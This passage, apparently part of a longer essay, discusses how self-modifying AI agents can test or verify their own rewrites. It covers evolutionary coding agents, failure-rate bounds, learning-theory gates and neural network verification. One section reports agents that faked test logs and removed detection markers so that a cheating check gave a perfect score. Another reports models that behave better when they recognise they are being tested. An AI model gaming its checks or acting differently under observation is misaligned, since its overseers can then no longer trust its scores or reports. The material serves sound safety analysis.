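People who favour this method accept that an agent may have to run a changed program to learn what it does, but they argue that the agent doesn't have to become that program. The difference matters most when the change affects the agent's values. Suppose Gandhi could give the murder pill to an exact copy of himself while a doctor watched. The copy might say it felt fine and recommend the pill. If the original saw the copy attack the doctor, he could ignore the recommendation, because he would still be judging by his unchanged values.

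A copy would be less help to someone deciding whether to become a parent, because it could only describe parenthood to her. Its testimony would still be better evidence than a survey of strangers, since it started with her tastes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but Zhang and colleagues think that proving a rewrite useful is impossible in practice for AI systems. Even a tool for running tests, which might seem certain to help an agent that writes software, may work well in one set-up and confuse the agent in another.

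Each agent in their system consists of a language model, which never changes, and a Python program that determines what the model reads and which tools it can use. The agents can rewrite this program. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
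2. That agent studies the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent, while the old version stays in the archive.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well.
5. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code. Otherwise, it discards the agent.

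A new agent can be kept even if it scores lower than its parent. This does little harm because the parent is still available, and the new agent's descendants may turn out well. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version of the system, which gives up this kind of exploration, reached only 39.7% on the main test.

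That test was SWE-bench, in which agents try to fix real problems reported in Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from fairly ordinary changes. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and they began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

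Two of the new agents show why running them was necessary. Both came from attempts to give the agent finer control over editing. One kept the old editing command and added options to it, while the other replaced it with a command that swaps one exact passage for another. The first scored 23.3% and the second 40.5%. A programmer reading the code might have guessed that the simpler command would work better, but could hardly have predicted a 17-point gap.

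The gains carried over to conditions that were not used to select the agents. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the best one 59.5%. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

However, a score becomes less reliable once a system has used it to pick a winner. During the Polyglot run, each agent attempted at most 50 tasks, and the best agent scored 38.0%. On the full set it scored only 30.7%, while the first agent's score barely changed, from 14.0% to 14.2%. Part of the winner's lead on the 50 tasks was probably luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high.

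### Agents that gamed their own checks

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes two ways agents defeated their own checks. In the first, an agent wrote a log showing that it had run its tests and passed them all, though it had run none. It later read the log and concluded that its changes worked. This seems to have been as much a mistake as a trick, since the agent misled itself. Zhang and colleagues found that the model tended to invent tool use like this when its input was very long.

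They then asked the system to fix the problem, which led to a clearer case of cheating. The agent's program put special markers in its records whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in text the model had written itself, the model was faking tool use, and the agent lost points. After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting invented results from the model's text. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check could no longer detect faked tool use.

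A gate that accepted whichever agent scored highest would have chosen the agent that cheated. It could cheat because it could rewrite part of the code used to measure it. The firm's ordering agent would be unsafe for the same reason if its planner could edit the outer routine. Zhang and colleagues had at least hidden the code that calculated the score, and they report that agents cheated more often when they could read it. Although the method relies on running programs, the researchers had to read this agent's code changes, which the archive had recorded, to find out that its score was meaningless.

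### Later systems

Several groups have built similar systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the score of SICA, a coding agent that edits its own code, rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine selects which agent to modify next based on each agent's own score and the scores of its descendants, and it reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

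Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence an agent sees before it proposes a modification. Earlier systems showed the agent the record of a single failure. Their system lets it compare its records on several tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. They ran their system and the Huxley-Gödel Machine from the same starting agents and allowed each system 200 task evaluations.

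| Test | Starting agent | After the Huxley-Gödel Machine | After the Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The last two rows show how the agents that evolved on Polyglot scored on tests they had not evolved on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but it gained less than 2 on one of these tests and lost more than 3 on the other. A loss that small could easily be due to chance. Still, the agent clearly hadn't improved at programming in general nearly as much as its Polyglot score suggested.

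The Mendel Gödel Machine's gains carried over much better. But its lead in the first row is only three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Some newer designs relax such limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites Hyperagents, a system that can also rewrite its own procedure for modifying itself. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it, uses a second agent to review the first agent's work before the full test, and lets the reviewer evolve too. This could produce better reviewers, but later reviewers may not apply the standard the original agent would have used.

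*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it is working on a problem. This is closer to making a change than to testing one first. AIDE² is more conservative and keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

### What a run without failures establishes

A score of 50% on a programming test may be enough to choose between two agents. Safety usually requires evidence that a failure is very rare, and getting that evidence from trials takes a large number of them.

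Suppose a changed copy would fail on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, and someone tests it on N inputs drawn independently from the same source. The probability that it passes every test is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

The probability of N trials without a failure is about 5% when the failure rate p is 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. At a higher failure rate, the probability would be less than 5%. So N trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate.

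A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million such trials, which would take one machine 57 years at ten minutes per trial. If the copy fails even once, the tester needs about 4.7 million trials for the same bound. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent makes a million changes, and each can carry a risk of only about 1 in 100 million. Showing that by testing would take some 300 million trials per change, all without a failure.

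The bound also assumes that the tester is checking one candidate, not searching for one that passes. If an agent proposes 100 rewrites, each with a failure rate of exactly 3/N, about five will get through N trials without a failure. An agent that keeps proposing rewrites until one passes will therefore end up with a less reliable program than the test seems to show.

Finally, the bound holds only for inputs like those tested. The routine for finding the lowest cost, which started at 999,999, passed a thousand tests on office supplies, and a million more tests like those would not have shown that it fails on lists of large building projects.

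### Exhaustive trials within a time limit

Trials can support a stronger conclusion when there are few enough cases to try them all. Moser and colleagues prove this for the usual procedure, which runs the present agent and each of B proposals for up to T steps and accepts a proposal only if it scores higher than the present agent. An answer that takes more than T steps counts as 0. The procedure reliably finds an improvement in this time-limited score if the batch contains one.

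To guarantee that it finishes, the procedure also has to limit the time for generating each proposal and skip any that take longer. Moser and colleagues add that the limits can vary from case to case, as long as the procedure can calculate them.

A candidate cannot defeat this gate by running it on itself and then doing the opposite of what the gate predicts. The gate runs several agents for up to T steps each, so running all of it takes more than the T steps the candidate is allowed, and the candidate times out and scores 0.

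However, a long series of correct approvals can still make an agent worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In its ten-task version, the measured score counts right answers that arrive within the time limit, and the true score also counts late ones.

| Updates accepted | Right and on time | Right but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
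| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first agent solves all ten tasks but always waits until just after the time limit to answer. Each update makes the agent solve one more of these tasks immediately and get another wrong. The gate registers the gain but not the loss, because late and wrong answers both count as 0. Over five updates, the measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5.

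Nobody in this example is trying to fool the gate, and the gate makes no mistakes by its own standard. The result is bad only for users who would have waited longer for an answer. If a late answer is useless to them, the last agent is the best of the six.

A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with a larger limit from time to time. The tester should compare the latest agent with the original as well as with its predecessor, since a single update lowers the score by only one point, and this is another reason to keep old versions. Moser and colleagues do not say how quickly the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of these larger tests.

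### Changes to what an agent can learn

A modification may also affect how an agent learns from examples, and a good score on those examples can then stop being evidence that it will do well on new ones. Suppose the firm's ordering agent uses records of 100 past orders to predict which future orders will arrive late. If it considers only rules such as "orders above a certain price arrive late", a rule that fits all 100 records will probably work for later orders too. But if it also considers rules with a separate exception for every order, it can fit any records at all, so finding a rule that fits perfectly doesn't help it predict the next order.

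The usual measure of this flexibility, or capacity, is the VC dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of examples for which each possible set of answers has a matching rule in the family. For the rules about price, it is 1. For any single order, one rule classifies it as late and another as on time, but no rule classifies the cheaper of two orders as late and the more expensive one as on time.

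A standard guarantee in learning theory is that, with enough examples, an agent will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one available to it, whatever source the examples come from. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that an agent that can change its own family of rules keeps this guarantee if and only if one fixed limit applies to the capacity of every family it could reach. If changes can keep raising the capacity without limit, no number of examples will be enough for all the families, even if each family's capacity is finite.

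They propose a rule with two gates. The agent trains on m examples and keeps others back for validation. It accepts a change only if

- the new version's error on the validation examples is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, and
- the new version belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K(m).

Here τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and ε is chosen so that, with high probability, every rule in the family has a validation error within ε of its true error.

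Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01, so the validation error has to fall by at least 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the old version's true error is at least 0.28 and the new version's is at most 0.27, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.01. Every accepted change lowers the true error by at least this much, so the agent can accept only a limited number of changes. If it starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, it can accept at most 20.

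The capacity limit also solves the problem of the 100 rewrites. Because ε covers every rule in the family at once, the agent can test any number of proposals on the same validation examples without raising its chance of accepting a bad one by luck. This works only if someone fixes the family, the margin and the limit before looking at those examples.

In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent that kept increasing its capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, while one that followed the two-gate rule reached 0.350. That is about 14% lower, although they report a 17% improvement.

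The rule probably can't be applied to large neural networks. The margin ε grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of capacity to the number of validation examples. With a capacity of a billion and a million examples, this square root is about 32, but an error cannot exceed 1, so the gate would reject every change. Yet networks with far more capacity than the theory allows often learn well. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the risk builds up over hundreds of changes. That may be true, but their theorem shows only that an agent without a capacity limit loses its guarantee, and such an agent might still keep learning.

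### Where a trial differs from real use

All these results assume that a copy behaves in a trial as the successor would in use. A language model may not, because it can sometimes tell that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. Later that month, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave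 more in some cases.

As a rough calculation, suppose a copy misbehaves only when it fails to recognise a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Only a tenth of the trials then provide any evidence, so N trials without a failure give a bound of 30/N instead of 3/N. If the copy recognises every test, no number of trials will reveal the problem. The plan-picker doesn't pose this risk, because it receives only a list of plans and its code treats every list the same way.

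Trials can also do harm. If Gandhi's copy injures the doctor, deleting the copy does not undo the injury. Liu and colleagues ran their agents in isolated containers with no network access, and they warn that an agent with access to outside systems could spread unintended changes that are hard to reverse. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Stricter isolation reduces this danger, but makes a trial less like real use and may make it easier for the copy to recognise that it is in a trial.

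Some effects appear only after long use. Suppose a firm's new planner always orders from the cheapest of three suppliers. It saves money on every order in a week's trial, but over two years the other two suppliers might go out of business, and the remaining one could then raise its prices. The firm can run a copy of the planner thousands of times on old records, but it can't speed up its suppliers to see how they would respond. It could let the new planner place a tenth of its orders at first and keep the old planner ready to take over. This would limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, but a tenth of the orders might be too few to affect the suppliers. If the firm discovers the problem only after the other two have closed, restoring the old planner won't bring them back.

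## Whether trained neural networks can be verified like designed programs

The reply from design depends on someone having chosen the parts of a program for reasons they can state. A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network does well on examples, so nobody chooses them for reasons they can state. The finished network comes with no invariants and no explanation of why it works. The most capable AI systems are networks of this kind, so even if the reply is right about designed programs, it may be little help in judging the next change to such a system.

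### What kind of program a network is

Engineers choose a trained network's sequence of operations, so it isn't an arbitrary program, and they can prove some things from that sequence before training starts. For example, many image classifiers end with a step that turns any list of scores into probabilities, so their outputs add up to 1 whatever their weights are.

Trained neural networks are hard to verify because checking them takes a lot of computation and the specification is difficult to write. Rice's theorem does not rule out verification, since, as Melo and colleagues pointed out, a fixed network always halts and has only finitely many possible inputs.

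It makes more sense to ask whether a particular property of a network is designed. An image classifier, for example, is designed to return valid probabilities, but its ability to recognise cats isn't designed, because nobody can show in advance that training will find weights that do this.

Checking can be very expensive in the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks that encode logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or C is true", and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can test one condition by calculating

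1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. By combining such tests, one can build a network that produces a certain output for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly verify every network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and most computer scientists believe that no method can.

Like the reduction from the halting problem, this argument concerns networks in general rather than any particular one. The best tools in the competition solved all 100 puzzle networks, which had up to 100 variables.

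### Bounding the output of a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

y = h₁ + h₂.

Many real networks are built from the same kind of step, a weighted sum followed by replacing negative results with 0. Someone wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.3.

The simplest method is abstract interpretation with intervals. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. Likewise, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.2, so h₂ lies in the same range. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 0.4, which is true but doesn't prove the claim.

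The true maximum of y is only 0.2. The intervals overestimate it because h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.4, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is 0.6. The method records the range of each value but not the fact that both depend on the same input.

Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 recovers some of this information. If x₂ is at most 0.5, then h₁ ≤ 0.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.1. If x₂ is at least 0.5, then h₁ ≤ 0.1 and h₂ ≤ 0.2. In both cases y ≤ 0.3, which proves the claim.

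The method is sound, since no input makes the output exceed the bound it gives, but it is incomplete. With k equal pieces, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2/k, so proving y ≤ 0.21 takes 20 pieces, and no number of pieces proves y ≤ 0.2. The number of boxes to check also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of 5 inputs gives 32 boxes, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each gives about 10⁹²⁵ boxes.

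Better methods keep track of how values depend on each other. When z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 0.2)/2. Applying this to both h₁ and h₂ gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.2)/2 + (x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)/2 = x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

Here x₂ cancels out, so the proof needs no splitting. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) describes two families of shapes, zonotopes and polyhedra, that can record such dependencies where intervals cannot.

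A verifier can also split on the signs of the sums instead of the inputs. If x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 are both positive, y equals 2x₁ − 1, which is at most 0.2. If only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 0.2. If neither is positive, y is 0. These four cases prove that the maximum is exactly 0.2. A network with 300 such steps could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, but good bounds often let a verifier rule out a huge number of them at once.

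### What current verifiers can do

The annual verification competition gives the clearest picture of what these methods can do. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). In 2026, 13 tools took part, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions about 467 networks. Each question is whether a network's outputs always meet some condition for a given range of inputs. Within a time limit, a tool has to prove that they do or find an input for which they don't.

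The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with the kind of linear bounds used above. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies.

| What the network does | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
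| Classifies photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sorts small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifies small pictures with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Recognises traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The tool settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers that were about 2,000 times smaller. Language models are also transformers, and they are far larger than any network in the competition. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters.

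Most of the properties are modest. A typical one is that a picture the network classifies correctly keeps its label if each pixel changes slightly. In the transformer benchmark, each colour value could change by 1 part in 255. Another benchmark tested whether a network would still recognise an object if the camera moved by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A network that labelled every picture a cat would pass all such tests on pictures of cats. People verify these properties because they can state them exactly, whereas nobody can exactly define a picture of a cat.

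The sentence classifiers come closest to the problems of a chatbot. One is meant to detect when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. The specification requires the same label for every point in a box that contains several rewordings of a sentence. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, but the specification failed in 662 of them. A proof covers only the small network, because nobody has verified the language model that produces the 30 numbers.

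Training can make a network easier to verify. Certified training does this by reducing an error measure that includes a bound on how badly the network could do if its inputs changed slightly. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One labels 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% of test pictures a verifier can prove that the label stays correct when colour values change by up to 2 parts in 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Certified training is the closest that training comes to the engineering practice of rejecting designs that can't be proved correct, but in these examples it lowers accuracy considerably.

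Networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. One benchmark in the competition rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses a theoretical result that networks suited to interval bounds can approximate the functions people care about, but the known construction is probably exponentially large. An agent that wanted its successors to be verifiable would therefore have to choose how they compute their outputs as well as what those outputs are.

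A verifier is itself a program and may have faults. The organisers penalised 8 of the 13 tools for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, including the winner, which was penalised for one answer. Other faults can go unnoticed. On the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Those results may have been right, but the organisers penalised ACT ten times on other benchmarks, and a false proof on this one would probably not show up because the benchmark's builders had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples.

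Even a correct proof usually applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an output very close to a limit may fall on the wrong side of it. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to supply a proof that a separate program can check. This would also make it safer to use verifiers that nobody fully understands. Vibecheck, the tool that came second, was built largely by AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, over two months.

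The competition's new specification format can also express properties that involve more than one network. An agent could therefore compare a retrained network with the old one, as the programmer did with the two plan-picking routines. Any proof would cover only a given range of inputs.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

The verifiers above treat the weights as a mass of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm the weights implement, and their explanation could serve as the design that a trained network lacks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on very small transformers that each take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest.

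They found that the networks use a simple method. Attention, the mechanism that determines how much a transformer uses each part of its input, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The network then copies the number with the most weight, which is nearly always the largest.

A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. It shows that the average network is right 99.92% of the time. Gross and colleagues then used their explanation to write shorter proofs. One breaks the network into its separate pathways, checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst case for the rest. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Another proof relies more heavily on the explanation and takes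 only 2²¹ operations, but it guarantees only 70.2% accuracy.

The bound falls because the explanation is incomplete. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, though in practice they mostly don't. Gross and colleagues regard this as a major obstacle for larger networks.

Their proofs each combine a general argument, which holds for any weights, with a calculation on the particular weights. This would suit an agent that keeps retraining itself, because the agent would only have to repeat the calculation each time. Gross and colleagues did this for 151 networks trained from different random starting weights. If a new network solved the task in a different way, the bound would still be true but might be too low to be useful.

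However, a bound on average accuracy is a weak safety guarantee. An accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof does not identify them.

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand for this one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) explains how to construct such proofs automatically, using a crosscoder, which is a second model trained to describe a network's activity in all its layers as a combination of a few features. Suppose the description of one layer is off by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K. The error after the next layer is then at most

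Kε + δ,

where δ is the new error in describing that layer. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error from a single layer. For whole language models the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything, although the paper does obtain useful ones for some individual layers of a model that writes simple stories.

Other recent work proves smaller claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing transformers so that people can state and check claims about parts of them, for instance that one part makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on a given set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that an explanation found on one input also holds for similar inputs. It tests one application, deciding which parts of a network to remove, on a model with 1,218 parameters. These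 methods may improve quickly, but so far no one has proved anything of this kind about the overall behaviour of a large language model.

### Estimating a network's behaviour without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, hopes to estimate how often a network misbehaves by analysing its weights, without needing a proof. The small network with two inputs illustrates the idea. If both inputs are random numbers spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the average gap between them is a third of 0.2, or 1/15. Since x₁ is the larger half the time, the average of h₁ is half of that, or 1/30. The average of h₂ is the same, so the average of y is 1/15, or about 0.067. Running the network on a thousand random inputs instead would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.002.

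Exact calculations like this quickly become impossible in a large network. The Alignment Research Center's method instead passes a summary of the possible values, such as their average and spread, from layer to layer. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for a simple kind of network with random weights, this method estimates the average more accurately than sampling when the layers are wide enough.

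A network with random weights has not learned anything, so this is only a first step. The centre compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the starting case. It would then need to follow how training adds structure to the weights and use that structure to improve the estimate. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the centre's work, describes the centre's guiding idea as a conjecture that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Competing with sampling* says that its first attempt to state this idea formally does not quite make sense.

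Trials usually miss very rare failures, but the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to infer how often catastrophic failures would happen without having seen one. The method might also help with a network that recognises tests and behaves well in them. According to jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running*, the centre argues that a sufficiently capable system is unlikely to be fooled by staged opportunities to misbehave, and it is offering more than $150,000 in prizes for better estimators.

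Even a successful estimator would have two limitations. It would estimate an average over a chosen set of inputs, so it would miss failures that occur only outside that set. It would also need a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies the network's output as catastrophic or not. The estimate could be no better than the detector, and writing the detector is again a problem of specification.

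### Specifying safety in the real world

Some researchers want to prove much more than these methods can. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to keep control of machines far more capable than people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, set out the general plan in 2024. The plan requires a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable in that model, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

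Tegmark answers the objection that nobody understands trained networks by proposing that people let training discover an algorithm and then extract it. In his example, an automated system studied a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code that did the same. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those not used in training. The proof is about the code and not the network, but that doesn't matter if people run the code and discard the network, using training only to find a designed program.

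Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition is unusually favourable because it has a short algorithm and an exact specification. It may not be possible to extract a language model's knowledge of medicine, for instance, as a program much easier to understand than the model. Extracting a program as complicated as the network would achieve very little.

Critics mainly doubt that anyone can provide the model of the world and the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he says, a prover would need far more accurate data about the present state of the world than it could get. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that proving that something will not harm people biologically would take something like a thousand years of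 progress in microbiology, because scientists do not even know what much of human genetic material does.

Suppose an AI is allowed to order DNA from a laboratory. Engineers could prove that it never orders a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, since that only requires comparing the text of each order with the list. To prove that no order will make anybody ill, they would have to know what every other sequence does inside a human body.

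In a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed with his conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence that they face big challenges. But he expects much more powerful adversaries and much more mathematically sophisticated AI over the next decade, so past experience may be a poor guide.

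Recent progress in AI-written proofs supports his point that the labour of proving things may soon stop being the main obstacle. It does much less to answer Dickson, because a better prover does not supply missing facts about the world. A stronger reply is that a guarantee need not describe the whole world. Where the facts are unknown, a cautious model can allow for many possibilities, much as an interval allows for every value in a range. But as with intervals, allowing for everything that might happen may leave the verifier unable to prove that any useful action is safe.

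The critics therefore have a strong case against a proof that an AI will never cause harm, but a weak one against proofs about which files it can read, how much it can spend or which machines it can control. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Part of the reason is that people who built only verified tools would be at a disadvantage against those who built capable general systems.

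### An unverified network inside a verified shell

A common compromise is to leave the network unverified and put a verified program around it, as in the firm's ordering agent. This also works for moving machines, such as a car driven by a network, with a short program that brakes whenever an obstacle ahead is too close. At 30 metres per second, a car that can slow down by 6 metres per second every second needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. Half a second's delay adds 15 metres, for a total of 90. If the program always takes over while at least 90 metres remain, the car will stop before it hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs.

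As with the firm's planner, the engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But the proof relies on facts about the road. If ice reduces the braking to 2 metres per second every second, the car needs 225 metres to stop, and after braking for 75 metres it would hit the obstacle at about 24 metres per second. The engineers could assume ice all the time, but then the car would brake for obstacles 240 metres away even on dry roads. The proof also does not cover the case where a driver behind fails to stop.

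The program also needs information about the obstacle. If that comes from a camera and another network, the guarantee holds only when that network is right, and nobody can yet prove that it always will be. In the verification competition, the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector for 52-by-52-pixel pictures. Each property was only that the detector would still find a particular object in a particular picture after small changes to the picture. Radar measurements might be easier to reason about, but they also contain errors.

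A shell can do much less for an AI that gives medical advice. A program can easily prevent the AI from sending more than 500 words or contacting anyone but the patient. But whether the advice is good depends on what the words mean and what is wrong with the patient. Refusing to answer may also be dangerous if the patient is having a heart attack. A second network could judge the advice before the patient sees it, but the shell would then depend on a network that nobody has verified.
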